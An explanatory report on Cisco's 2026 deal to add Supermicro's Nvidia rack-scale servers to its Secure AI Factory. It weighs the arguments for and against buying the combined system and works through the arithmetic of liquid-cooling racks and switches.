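# Cisco's 2026 partnership with Supermicro in the Secure AI Factory with Nvidia

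## What Cisco, Nvidia and Supermicro announced

Cisco Secure AI Factory with Nvidia is a package of servers, networking, security and software for data centers that train and run AI models. Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, developed it with the chip designer Nvidia and tests the parts together before selling them. On 25 August 2026, Cisco announced a partnership with the server maker Supermicro (Cisco, 2026). Cisco planned to start offering Supermicro's high-density Nvidia servers, some liquid-cooled and some air-cooled, as part of the package in October 2026.

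The new agreement is between Cisco and Supermicro. *Partners Hope Cisco-Supermicro Deal Will Fill 'Gap'* (Burke and Kovar, 2026) reports that a Cisco spokesperson called it the first strategic partnership agreement between the two companies, and that Supermicro declined to comment. Nvidia was part of the package from the beginning. The Supermicro machines on offer use its chips, and Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano supplied a statement for Cisco's release.

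Some trade outlets did not cover this agreement until early September. Mitchell (2026), in *Cisco expands Secure AI Factory with Supermicro deal*, reported on 4 September that the companies had disclosed no financial terms, so the public does not know what Cisco pays Supermicro or whether it has promised to buy a minimum quantity.

### GPUs, servers, racks and clusters

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits training and running AI models, which both mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers. A model consists mostly of such tables, and the numbers in them are called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model's output improves, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

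A server is a computer that does work for other machines over a network. An AI server often holds eight GPUs and one or more central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that direct the work. Technicians stack servers in racks, steel cabinets about two meters tall, and connect the racks through switches, which forward data between machines. Servers that work together on one job form a cluster.

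A single GPU doesn't have enough memory to train a large AI model. Supermicro's product page *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 331 terabytes of GPU memory for a block of 1,152 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, or about 287 gigabytes per GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it takes four of these GPUs just to hold it. Training needs far more memory, because the machine also has to store, for every parameter, the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter in total, which comes to 16,000 gigabytes, or 56 GPUs, before loading any training data. In practice, developers use thousands of GPUs so that training takes weeks or months rather than years.

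When a model is split over many GPUs, they have to exchange partial results many times a second, and none can continue until the exchange is done. Slow links leave these very expensive chips idle, so Nvidia connects small groups of GPUs directly with NVLink, its own high-speed connection. Traffic between GPUs in different racks travels over a back-end network of switches. A separate front-end network links the servers to users, storage and the outside world.

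A rack-scale system is a full rack of processors that the manufacturer designs, cools and sells as a single computer. The industry calls a data center built to train and run AI models an AI factory. The metaphor is commercial. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Cisco expands rack-scale secure AI factory infrastructure for neocloud and sovereign clouds* (2026), Nvidia vice president Mark Hamilton spoke of "generating tokens and generating revenue." Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and many AI services charge by the token.

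### Who makes what, and for whom

Cisco mainly sells switches, routers and network security, and it owns Splunk, whose software collects and searches the records that computers produce. Nvidia designs GPUs, CPUs, networking chips and the software that runs on them. Supermicro buys chips from Nvidia and others and builds servers and whole racks around them. It is a much larger server maker than Cisco. Burke and Kovar cite the market researcher IDC, which estimated that Supermicro had $9.3 billion in server revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up 129 percent, and 7.6 percent of the world market, while Cisco was not among the top five.

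Cisco aims the expanded package at ordinary companies, neoclouds and sovereign clouds. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs. A sovereign cloud runs under one country's control so that its data stays under that country's law. Cisco's release does not name as buyers the hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which design much of their own equipment. Cisco expects to sell equipment wherever customers run their AI. "We literally don't have a preference," Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, said in Axios' *Cisco expands Nvidia partnership for AI data center boom*.

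### From a security design to a full rack

Cisco (2025) introduced the Secure AI Factory on 18 March 2025, at Nvidia's GTC conference, as a design for ordinary companies with security at its center. The launch text, reprinted nearly in full in Manila Bulletin's *Cisco delivers secure AI infrastructure with NVIDIA*, deals mostly with protection at three levels: the network and servers, the programs running on them, and the AI application itself. Several of the features were still planned. For instance, Cisco said it would "in the future" enforce security rules on Nvidia's BlueField chips, small processors that handle network traffic inside a server.

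In October 2025 Cisco added switches built around Nvidia's Spectrum-X chips. It also set out a reference architecture for neoclouds and sovereign clouds, based on the principles of Nvidia's own. A reference architecture is a published plan for which parts to use and how to connect them. The following month Cisco (2025) launched Unified Edge, a single unit with computing, networking and storage for "the edge", meaning places such as shops and factories where the data originates.

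On 16 March 2026, Cisco extended the Secure AI Factory to sites such as hospitals, warehouses and moving vehicles by supporting a smaller Nvidia GPU in Unified Edge and in its own servers (Cisco, 2026). It also announced that BlueField chips could enforce firewall rules, which it had promised at the launch a year earlier, and introduced a faster switch, based on Spectrum-X, that can move 102.4 terabits of data per second. Buyers of large installations could now choose between two designs. One complied with the Nvidia Cloud Partner (NCP) design, Nvidia's reference architecture for cloud providers. The other followed the same principles but used Cisco's own Silicon One switch chips.

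By the spring of 2026 Cisco had the network for a very large cluster and a small computer for the factory floor. For the servers in between it relied on its own line, the Unified Computing System (UCS). A presentation from Cisco (2026) shows UCS machines as the computing layer for every stage of AI work, up to "dense GPU" servers for training. But Cisco had no rack-scale, liquid-cooled computer. NAND Research's *Cisco Expands Secure AI Factory with NVIDIA, adds Supermicro as Partner* identifies this as the gap that Supermicro fills. NAND Research does paid work for technology companies, possibly including these, but bias toward Cisco would hardly explain why it pointed out a gap in Cisco's products. The head of one large Cisco dealer similarly told Burke and Kovar that Cisco "does not have a full portfolio of rack-scale AI servers."

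### The package, layer by layer

In a question-and-answer document issued with the announcement, Cisco (2026) set out the main components. NAND Research adds the names of the storage and software partners. Together they give this list:

| Layer | Main parts | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale computing | NVL72 rack-scale systems; HGX and MGX GPU servers | Supermicro, with Nvidia GPUs |
| Front-end network | N9300 switches with Silicon One chips | Cisco |
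| Back-end network | N9100 switches with Spectrum-X chips | Cisco, with Nvidia chips |
| Liquid cooling | Liquid-cooled servers; liquid-cooled N9000 switches | Supermicro for the servers, Cisco for the switches |
| AI software | Nvidia AI Enterprise | Nvidia |
| Storage | A choice of systems | NetApp, Everpure, Nutanix, Hitachi Vantara, VAST Data |
| Kubernetes, which distributes programs over a cluster | OpenShift; NKP | Red Hat; Nutanix |
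| Security | AI Defense, Hybrid Mesh Firewall, Isovalent Runtime Security | Cisco |
| Monitoring | Splunk | Cisco |
| Management | Cloud Control, with Nexus One for networks and Intersight for servers | Cisco |

Cisco calls the cooling arrangement "rack-to-fabric liquid cooling", meaning that liquid cools both the server racks and the network switches that make up the "fabric". Cisco also sells a new service, Cisco Validated Infrastructure Services (CVIS), whose specialists check a built cluster against its reference architecture.

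Nvidia supplies the GPUs, the AI software and the main chip in the back-end switches. Cisco describes itself as the only Nvidia technology partner with its own switches and its own network operating system in an NCP-compliant design. That can be true even though the back-end switches use Nvidia chips, because Cisco builds the switches and writes their operating system. The front-end switches use Cisco's own chips.

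Cisco's design for ordinary companies uses Silicon One switches for clusters below roughly 1,000 GPUs, according to ServeTheHome's *Cisco Secure AI Factory with NVIDIA Expands to Supermicro Rack-Scale Systems*. From there to more than 100,000 GPUs, the design uses Silicon One switches on the front end and Spectrum-X-based switches on the back end.

Cisco takes the first support call, triages the problem and passes it to whichever company made the part. ServeTheHome's editor-in-chief, Patrick Kennedy, asked on a call with Cisco who would replace a dead GPU or drive in a Supermicro server, and got the impression that Supermicro would. He also understood that chillers and other cooling equipment outside the rack would be available through a reseller agreement but would need extra engineering. A customer with no liquid cooling in the building would therefore have to do more than install the rack.

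### Vera Rubin NVL72, HGX Rubin NVL8 and the air-cooled servers

Vera Rubin NVL72 is the largest single computer in the deal. Vera is Nvidia's new CPU, Rubin is its new GPU, and 72 is the number of GPUs that NVLink joins into one group. The Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026) that the rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in 18 thin trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. Its GPU memory totals about 20.7 terabytes, which by the rule of thumb above would be just about enough to hold the working data for training a trillion-parameter model.

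Supermicro sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack and sells the racks in blocks of sixteen, each with a power budget of five megawatts. Buyers at that scale are most likely neoclouds, sovereign clouds or companies with unusually large AI programs. A company running a modest model for a few thousand employees would not need a system this large.

HGX is a smaller building block, a board of eight GPUs that fits in a single server. The HGX Rubin NVL8 server uses the same Rubin GPUs as the NVL72 rack, and nine of these servers fit in one rack, for the same total of 72 GPUs. NVLink connects all 72 GPUs directly in the NVL72, but in a rack of HGX servers it connects them only in groups of eight, and traffic between groups has to cross the slower back-end network. But a company can start with one HGX server and choose Intel or AMD CPUs instead of Nvidia's Vera. HGX should suit firms whose existing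 software expects Intel or AMD chips, and models that run comfortably on eight GPUs.

Cisco refers to "liquid- and air-cooled systems", but Supermicro has said that Vera Rubin platforms are fully liquid-cooled "from this generation forward", so customers who want air cooling have to choose something else. According to ServeTheHome, Supermicro plans to supply the HGX B300, an eight-GPU server from Nvidia's previous generation, in both air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions. It will also supply servers based on MGX, Nvidia's modular server design, with GPUs on plug-in cards. These machines suit a company that has an ordinary air-cooled data center and doesn't want to install liquid-cooling pipes. The planned range also includes the GB300 NVL72, the previous generation's rack-scale system.

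### What remains for Cisco's own servers

Cisco stressed that its UCS line was still strategic, answering "Absolutely" to that question in its own Q&A document. UCS is to keep running databases, virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical server) and other everyday company software, as well as inference. It also remains the base of Cisco AI PODs, which are smaller ready-made AI clusters. Unified Edge covers remote sites, and Supermicro handles the most demanding AI work.

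In theory, this division makes sense. Kennedy explains it by saying that Supermicro develops new servers much faster than the UCS team, which matters when Nvidia replaces its GPUs so often, and that it already has the facilities to assemble and test large AI clusters. Designing a competing rack from scratch would have taken time that Cisco probably did not have.

Cisco already had its own dense GPU servers and has now added Supermicro's eight-GPU servers, so the two lines overlap. One dealer who spoke to Burke and Kovar asked, "When do I pick UCS and when do I pick Supermicro?" Cisco sorts the two by type of work but doesn't assign mid-sized training jobs to either. Delivery times may decide the choice in practice, since another dealer put the wait for a UCS server at six to nine months. A third thought Cisco had concluded that UCS was in a "no-win" position and was concentrating on the network.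 All three spoke anonymously. They sell Cisco equipment, so they know the delays at first hand, but they are guessing about Cisco's strategy. Cisco reported double-digit growth in its server business for the most recent quarter, which suggests it isn't retreating from servers.

### Orders and installations since October

Cisco planned to take orders from October 2026 through its channel partners, independent firms that sell and install its products. Three of them, World Wide Technology, ePlus and NTT DATA, gave supporting statements for the August release. Cisco's software for managing the Supermicro servers was due sometime in the last quarter of 2026, so early buyers might have received the servers before the software.

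Supermicro (2026) announced on 23 September that it was shipping the main machine, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The announcement was about Supermicro's sales in general, so it does not establish that any Cisco customer has received a rack.

As of early December 2026, no news report appears to have confirmed that orders through Cisco opened on schedule, and no customer has been publicly identified as running the combined system. Neither a missed date nor a quiet start would necessarily make the news, so the lack of reports is weak evidence either way. The closest to a known customer is Sharon AI, a neocloud whose chief executive, James Manning, praised the platform in Cisco's August release. He wrote in the present tense, as if the equipment were already in use, but Cisco did not plan to take its first order for a Supermicro machine until more than a month later, so he cannot have been describing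 experience with one bought under this deal.

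## The case for the combined system and the case for caution

Cisco and Nvidia argue that buyers lose more from an AI cluster that starts late or runs badly than they save by shopping around for parts. Jeetu Patel said in Cisco's August release that speed "only counts if it comes with control of data," manageable token costs and a real return on investment. A company that runs models on its own machines keeps its data in-house and doesn't pay an outside provider for each token.

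Justin Boitano of Nvidia said that "full-stack" infrastructure, meaning everything from the chips to the management software, gets into production sooner and produces more value per watt, but he gave no figures. He presumably mentioned watts because the electricity supply often limits the size of an AI data center, and GPUs draw power even while they wait for data.

Patel also told Axios that Cisco would support "every architectural variance that there is." This argument is more relevant to Cisco's shareholders than to its customers, who each have to choose and pay for one variant.

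### Why the sellers want to sell one system

Companies traditionally had one team for servers and another for networks. In SiliconANGLE's *Cisco and Nvidia take AI factories from rack to runtime* (2026), Nvidia's Hamilton said that the two came together only very late in a project, and that customers who order servers and networking from different vendors make many mistakes. One faulty link can slow down all the GPUs in a training cluster, whereas in an ordinary data center it may slow down only a few programs.

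Small error rates matter a lot at this scale. If installers get each connection right 99.99 percent of the time, a cluster with 10,000 connections has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of at least one bad connection. Somebody then has to find it, and if the servers, switches and cables came from different companies, each can plausibly blame the others.

In a blog post for Cisco, Patel described every week spent proving that the equipment works as a week of "capacity earning nothing." Supermicro's block of 1,152 GPUs could provide about 194,000 GPU-hours in a week. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, a week's delay would cost about $580,000 in revenue. Neoclouds are especially exposed to delays because, as Cisco's head of networking engineering, Will Eatherton, says in SiliconANGLE's *AI factories enter the execution era* (2026), they often have customers lined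 up by the time they order the GPUs.

If Cisco and Nvidia test one design thoroughly, they can find many of its faults in their own lab instead of leaving every buyer to find them. But installers can still plug in a cable incorrectly, and Patel acknowledged that compliance "at the architecture level" doesn't prove that they followed the design. Cisco's CVIS service is meant to check this in finished clusters. Jeremy Foster, who runs Cisco's server business, and Eatherton wrote in another post for Cisco that certification is "the starting line, not the outcome." They promised every CVIS customer a report on the cluster as built, with its test results.

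Hamilton also told SiliconANGLE that some of the world's largest lenders offer their preferred rates only to customers who follow Nvidia's NCP design. He called the policy a "huge selling point" for Cisco's sales staff but did not name the lenders. If he is right, the saving could be large, since buyers borrow heavily for these projects. But it would apply to any NCP-compliant cluster, including one from a competitor.

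The sellers also promise that the system will be easier to run once it is working. In *The network becomes the computer* (Furrier, 2026), Gilad Shainer, Nvidia's head of networking, says that putting Spectrum-X inside Cisco's switches gives companies a network built for AI with "the operating model that the enterprise world already runs on." Staff who already manage Cisco switches could use the same tools, and their company would need fewer new specialists.

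Some analysts outside the two companies make similar arguments. Loizeau (2026), in *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, a paper for the consultancy Analysys Mason, describes neoclouds that repeat one data center design across many sites. This spreads the engineering work over all of them, and factory testing replaces months of checks on location. Loizeau says construction then takes about 12 months or less, down from 24 or more. His argument supports standard designs in general, but it doesn't show that a buyer needs Cisco to supply one, since chip makers publish such designs for anyone to use.

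Zeus Kerravala of ZK Research comes closer to endorsing Cisco's package. In SiliconANGLE's *Democratizing the AI data center* (2026), he advises companies to avoid "DIY" clusters because rack-scale projects "fail on integration, not benchmarks." He also cites a shortage of engineers who can build such clusters. He gives no failure rates, so his advice rests on his experience and the plausibility of the argument.

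### What customers and dealers hope to get

All four companies that publicly praised the deal did so in Cisco's release, and only Sharon AI spoke as a customer. Its chief executive, James Manning, said the company no longer had to choose between performance, reliability and ease of management, and that NCP validation gave it confidence that its infrastructure was "optimized from day one."

Keith Townsend of the advisory firm The CTO Advisor writes in layer2c's *Executive Summary*, a draft assessment from May 2026, that Sharon AI had chosen Cisco for Australia's first Secure AI Factory, with 1,024 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Manning's remarks about management may therefore draw on that project, while his remarks about rack-scale systems concern future growth.

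The other three companies sell Cisco's products. Neil Anderson of World Wide Technology (WWT) said the partnership would let his firm deliver a more comprehensive solution, which was "exactly what our customers need now." Ken Farber of ePlus, which has customers in almost every industry, welcomed being able to offer them computing, networking, power and liquid cooling together. Vikesh Gumpalli of NTT DATA said the alliance "strengthens our full-stack differentiation in the market", which benefits NTT DATA first and its customers only indirectly. None of the four gave a measured result, and Cisco was unlikely to publish an unenthusiastic quotation.

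The dealers who spoke anonymously to Burke and Kovar liked the deal mainly because they wanted servers that would arrive. One said that Cisco could not get enough memory chips for its own servers and that Supermicro had them. Another called Supermicro "the big winner" because it gained another channel for its servers. The dealers' enthusiasm is more believable than the prepared statements, but it is weak evidence for the integrated design, since any server maker with enough memory chips would have solved the same problem.

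### Approval with reservations

NAND Research approves of the deal. It considers Cisco strongest in networking, security and monitoring, where it thinks Dell, HPE and Supermicro rely more on Nvidia's components or on narrower tools of their own. It considers Cisco weakest in computing, because Cisco resells GPU systems that customers can get from the same manufacturer through other channels. Buying directly from Supermicro would cost less, but the system would be less integrated.

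On this view, Cisco is betting that customers will pay extra for what surrounds the GPUs. NAND Research calls that "a safe bet," but it does paid work for technology companies, so its verdict deserves somewhat less weight.

Three months before the deal, layer2c had rated Cisco's computing much more highly. Townsend wrote that Cisco's own GPU servers competed directly with those of Dell and HPE "at every AI workload tier." The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Townsend was judging Cisco's eight-GPU servers and modular machines, while NAND Research was judging whether buyers need Cisco to get a 72-GPU rack, which is a different product.

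Townsend also called the Secure AI Factory a reference architecture, not a "vertically integrated platform", meaning Cisco doesn't make all the main layers itself. In his view, this lets customers choose among several storage suppliers, for example, but Cisco can't tune servers and storage to each other as closely as a company that makes both.

### Why a buyer might hold back

In *Cisco and Nvidia Go Rack Scale*, an article for the trade outlet eWeek, Gonzales (2026) accepts that a validated design could save work. But the buyer still has to decide whether it needs a rack-scale system, how heavily it will use one, what power and cooling upgrades the building requires, and whether the performance justifies the cost.

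Usage may be the most important of these. An owner pays for a GPU whether or not it is busy, while a renter can often pay only for the hours used. Suppose owning a GPU costs $2 for every hour of its life and renting one costs $4 per hour. Owning is then cheaper only if the GPU is busy more than half the time. At 25 percent use, each useful hour on the owned GPU costs $8, twice the rental price. Validation can get a cluster working sooner, but the owner still needs enough work to keep it busy.

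Eatherton answered, in his interview with SiliconANGLE, that many companies already spend heavily on tokens from outside providers and are in a hurry to move that work onto their own machines. This is a good answer for a company with a large, steady bill, but less useful to one that is still running pilots and doesn't know what its demand will be.

Timing is another reason to hesitate. Foster and Eatherton wrote for Cisco that the first rack-scale machine on its price list would be the older GB300 NVL72, with the Vera Rubin NVL72 "planned to follow." An early customer might have to buy the previous generation or wait.

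The package also leaves some doubt about who fixes a fault. Kerravala favors integrated systems and is one of the package's more favorable reviewers, but he tells buyers in SiliconANGLE to ask who is responsible when a GPU tray, a cooling loop and a network link could each be at fault. If the answer involves more than one company, he says, they should "keep pushing." Cisco takes only the first support call, so its package doesn't clearly pass this test. ServeTheHome nonetheless recommends it to companies that want "a single vendor accountable" for the cluster, though Cisco is less clearly accountable for the repair than for the first call.

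Dell, a competitor, makes the same point more harshly in *When the AI Factory Is a Franken-Stack*, which warns of an "escalation tax" when responsibility is split between vendors. Dell wants to sell its own package, and it is criticizing a different one from Cisco's, which combines Supermicro servers with storage software from VAST Data. Its claim that the customer's team has to route all the support tickets also doesn't fit Cisco's arrangement. But a customer could still wait while Cisco, Supermicro and Nvidia work out whose part has failed.

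Another worry is that the package will work well but be hard to leave. An essay from theCUBE Research, an analyst firm linked to SiliconANGLE, argues that "lock-in is what the reference architecture is made of." Customers accept each default setting because it is the quickest way to get started, and they see the combined cost of these choices only when they try to switch. The essay starts with Nvidia, whose GPUs run software hand-tuned over two decades.

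Cisco and Nvidia can answer that their network uses Ethernet, a common standard, and that customers may run SONiC, an open-source operating system, on the switches. But theCUBE Research's *Special Breaking Analysis*, which judges Nvidia "materially ahead of the field" in AI networking, argues that openness has to be assessed for the whole system, not just Ethernet. A customer could replace a switch fairly easily and still depend on Nvidia for almost everything that makes the GPUs useful.

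Network managers' preference has shifted toward separate products for AI work, IDC's Mark Leary reports in IEEE ComSoc's *IDC Survey of Networking Leaders*. Two years before IDC's latest study, two-thirds of the network managers it surveyed preferred a single platform to the best product in each category, according to TechTarget. Their reasons included stronger security, less complexity, lower costs and faster deployment, which are close to Cisco's sales pitch. Leary attributes the shift partly to growing expertise and partly to platforms that "fall short in delivering expected advantages."

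The survey covered more than 500 network executives and experts, but it was about networks, so it is a weaker guide to what people want in a liquid-cooled rack of GPUs. Leary also said that most organizations don't feel their staff can fully evaluate and select the right products, so some that want to assemble their own systems may be unable to do it well.

Axios raises the concern that the expansion takes Cisco further into a market where its partners, including Nvidia and the hyperscalers, are also strong competitors. Patel replied that the areas where they compete are small compared with those where they complement each other. That may be true today, but a buyer who plans to keep a cluster for several years still has to consider whether Cisco, Nvidia and Supermicro will want to keep supporting each other's products for that long.

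### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that dense clusters are hard to build and that testing helps, but they disagree about how much of the difficulty this package removes. Cisco claims that liquid-cooled racks and switches remove the power and cooling constraints that kept almost everyone except the hyperscalers from running the largest AI jobs. Gonzales counts power and cooling upgrades among the costs that buyers still have to work out.

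People also disagree about deployment time and about how much Cisco's network and security products are worth to a customer who can buy the same GPUs without them. Cisco promises to cut deployment and validation from months to weeks, but this helps only if those steps are what delay a project, rather than late parts or an unfinished building.

Customers who rely on Supermicro for repairs have reason to care about the export-control cases involving its staff, but neither Cisco's release nor the analysis by NAND Research mentions them. The combined system also has to compete on price with Dell, HPE and Supermicro itself. CRN's *Cisco Extends UCS Compute Price Protection, Quote Validity To 14 Days* reports that Cisco holds quotes on its own servers for 14 days, while Dell and HPE hold theirs for 30. If Cisco applies the same rule to Supermicro's racks, a customer with a slow approval process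 could lose the quoted price before signing.

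## Whether liquid-cooled racks and switches ease the heat problem

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a rack that draws 200 kilowatts gives off about as much heat as a hundred household space heaters. Cisco says in its question-and-answer document that systems such as the NVL72 can exceed 200 kilowatts per rack, and that liquid cooling then becomes "a system-level requirement rather than an option." This is consistent with Supermicro's figure of 227 kilowatts. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from another server maker, 2CRSi, gives a range of about 190 to more than 230 kilowatts.

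A 200-kilowatt rack gives off about as much heat as 18 typical ones. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), data center operators reported that their most common kind of rack draws just over 11 kilowatts on average, or 7.8 excluding a small number of very dense sites. Only 24 percent of operators had any rack of 30 kilowatts or more, up from 19 percent a year earlier.

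AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, found a much higher average of 27 kilowatts per rack in its 2026 survey, according to Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?*. The two surveys have different respondents, and Uptime asked about the most common rack, so a few very dense racks would hardly change a site's answer. But even a 27-kilowatt rack gives off less than a seventh of the heat of an NVL72.

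### Why air can't keep up

The same formula applies to any coolant:

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4.18 kilojoules of energy, compared with about 1.0 for air. If water warms by 10 °C as it passes through a 200-kilowatt rack, the flow needed is 200 ÷ (4.18 × 10), or about 4.8 kilograms per second. That is roughly 290 liters a minute, which a pipe about 55 millimeters wide can carry at a moderate speed.

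If the air warms by 15 °C, the same 200-kilowatt rack needs 200 ÷ (1.0 × 15), or about 13 kilograms of air per second. A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so the rack needs about 11 cubic meters per second. The front of a rack has an area of about 1.2 square meters, so the air would have to enter at about 9 meters per second (33 km/h) even if nothing blocked the opening. An 11-kilowatt rack needs only about 0.6 cubic meters per second, which enters at about half a meter per second.

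Stronger fans don't solve this, because doubling the airflow through the same equipment takes roughly eight times the fan power. Letting the air warm by more than 15 °C would reduce the flow needed, but the chips at the back of the server would then get hotter air. The tall metal fins that air-cooled chips need to shed heat also take up space. In an example from Nvidia, switching from air to liquid cooling shrank a system from six rack units to two (a rack unit is about 4.4 centimeters tall).

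The NVL72's GPUs have to sit close together because NVLink connects them over copper cables inside the rack, and copper can carry signals at NVLink's speed only over short distances. An operator therefore can't avoid the heat problem by spreading the GPUs over many racks.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

In a liquid-cooled rack, each hot chip sits against a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside. Coolant flowing through the channels absorbs the heat. Nvidia's coolant is 75 percent water and 25 percent propylene glycol, which lowers the freezing point and limits bacterial growth. The mixture holds slightly less heat than pure water, and cooling a 227-kilowatt rack takes roughly 340 liters a minute if the coolant warms by 10 °C.

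A manifold, a vertical pipe with a connector for each tray, distributes coolant within the rack and collects it again. The warm coolant then flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. Thin metal plates in the exchanger separate the rack's coolant from the building's water while letting heat pass between them. If the two liquids mixed, dirt from the building's pipes could clog the narrow channels in the cold plates.

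Supermicro offers CDUs that fit inside a rack and larger ones that stand in the row and serve several racks. ServerNews reported that the Vera Rubin racks now shipping come with a 1.8-megawatt unit. At 227 kilowatts per rack, that unit could serve seven racks.

The building's water loop carries the heat outdoors, where the operator has three main ways to release it. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans that blow outdoor air across it. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water, which cools the rest. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that can make water colder than the outdoor air but uses much more electricity.

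Supermicro also sells a "sidecar" for buildings with no water loop near the computers. This cabinet sits beside the rack and passes heat from the coolant to the air in the room. It needs no new water pipes, but the building's air conditioning still has to remove all the heat.

### How warm coolant can replace chillers

Coolant can enter Nvidia's Rubin servers at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Nvidia says the processors still run at full performance because they are hotter than the coolant and the cold plates touch them directly.

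Warm coolant is useful because heat flows unaided only from warmer things to cooler ones. Suppose each heat exchanger needs a 5 °C difference to work well. To supply the rack with coolant at 45 °C, the building's water has to reach the CDU at 40 °C, which a dry cooler can provide whenever the outdoor air is below about 35 °C. If the servers needed coolant at 25 °C, the outdoor air would have to be below about 15 °C, and in most places a chiller would have to run for much of the year.

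How much electricity an operator saves depends on the climate. Nvidia contrasts the Scottish Highlands with Phoenix, Arizona, where summer afternoons often exceed 40 °C. Ali Heydari, Nvidia's director of data center cooling, expects the company's design to need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year" in some climates. Even then, the operator has to buy chillers big enough for the hottest day, so it saves on electricity but not on the chillers themselves.

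Donnellan and colleagues write that cooling with little or no refrigeration is not yet practical in all climates, and they expect data center construction to accelerate in subtropical and desert regions. They think liquid cooling at higher temperatures will improve the industry's efficiency, but only over the longer term.

Operators can use liquid cooling to run chips harder or to avoid using chillers and evaporating water, but these two aims tend to conflict (Uptime Institute, 2025). A neocloud that rents out expensive GPUs may prefer colder coolant and accept a bigger electricity bill.

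#### Water and energy savings

Nvidia estimates that a conventional data center with cooling towers uses about 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt per year, and that its own design can reduce this to nearly zero in a favorable climate. The first number is plausible. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing one megawatt of heat by evaporation alone for a year would take about 3.5 million gallons. Less water evaporates in practice because towers lose some of their heat directly to the air and few data centers run at full load all the time.

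However, the near-zero figure applies to dry coolers. Supermicro's standard plan for Vera Rubin includes one-megawatt cooling towers, which normally consume water. Liquid cooling inside the rack doesn't guarantee low water use, so a customer who wants to save water would need to check the outdoor equipment in the quotation.

Nvidia estimates that liquid cooling saves a 50-megawatt site more than $4 million a year in cooling-related energy and water. At the same rate, Supermicro's five-megawatt block would save about $400,000 a year. At the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier, the block's 1,152 GPUs could bring in that much in about five days. Buyers of an NVL72 have to use liquid cooling regardless of the saving.

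### What liquid-cooled switches add

Many data centers already cool GPU servers with liquid but still cool network switches with air. Rack-to-fabric cooling extends liquid cooling to the switches. Christopher Liljenstolpe, an engineer who helped develop Cisco's first liquid-cooled switch, said network switches had been "sitting in the same hot, dense rack" as the servers while still relying on air.

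Cisco started on its prototype in 2022 and announced products in February 2026. The hardest part was cooling the optical modules, which convert electrical signals into light for fiber cables. Technicians need to be able to replace the modules, but each one also has to press tightly against a cold plate.

Only some of Cisco's switches have liquid cooling, so a customer who wants it from rack to fabric has to choose those models. They include the N9164F-NS6, which uses Nvidia's Spectrum-6 chip, and the N9364F-SG3-L, which uses Cisco's own chip and has no fans, according to Techstrong TV's *Cisco Silicon One Powered N9000 Switches with Faraz Taifehesmatian*. The front-end N9364E-SG2 and the back-end N9164E-NS4-O use fans.

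#### The switches' share of the heat

A cluster of sixteen NVL72 racks needs about 54 switches, arranged in two layers, to connect all its GPUs at full speed. Each rack gives off up to 227 kilowatts of heat, or 3,632 kilowatts for all sixteen. Cisco lists a typical power of 995 watts and a maximum of 2,779 watts for the N9364E-SG2 switch (Cisco, 2026), and a maximum of 3,000 watts for the N9164E-NS4-O (Cisco, 2026). Nvidia's manual for its own liquid-cooled Spectrum-6 switch gives a typical power of 2.8 to 3.3 kilowatts, depending on the optical modules. Cisco's N9164F-NS6 uses the same chip, so it probably draws a similar amount.

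| Assumed power per switch | Heat from 54 switches | Share of the cluster's heat |
|---|---|---|
| 995 W | 54 kW | 1.5% |
| 3,000 W | 162 kW | 4.3% |
| 3,300 W | 178 kW | 4.7% |

These totals leave out storage and other equipment, and including them would make the switches' share slightly smaller. Either way, the switches give off less than 5 percent of the heat, so cooling them with liquid makes little difference to the total the cluster has to get rid of.

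#### A smaller air-cooling system

Liquid-cooled switches help mostly by reducing the need for air conditioning. At 3 kilowatts each, 54 air-cooled switches give off as much heat as about 15 typical racks and need 9 cubic meters of air per second. An operator who has already paid for pumps, pipes and coolant distribution units would also have to provide this air cooling.

Liquid-cooled switches can share the servers' coolant. Nvidia's manual specifies a supply temperature of 17 to 45 °C for its Spectrum-6 switches and a flow of 5.7 liters a minute for the model with plug-in optical modules. At that rate, 54 switches need about 310 liters a minute, only about as much as one more NVL72 rack.

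Some equipment still needs air cooling. Cisco says it is working toward liquid cooling for storage and power supplies. Supermicro claims that liquid cooling captures a little over 98 percent of the heat in its HGX Rubin NVL8 servers. A full rack of nine gives off about 216 kilowatts, so the remaining 2 percent is about 4 kilowatts, nearly as much as many ordinary racks give off. Across sixteen racks, the air in the room would have to carry away up to 70 kilowatts.

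Cisco claims an energy improvement of nearly 70 percent for its new liquid-cooled switches, but this mainly reflects a faster chip. Cisco compares one new switch with the six older ones needed to provide the same bandwidth. A 70 percent saving would mean the new switch uses 30 percent of the power of six old ones, or 1.8 times as much as one old switch. Replacing six switches with one could explain the entire improvement, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of liquid cooling.

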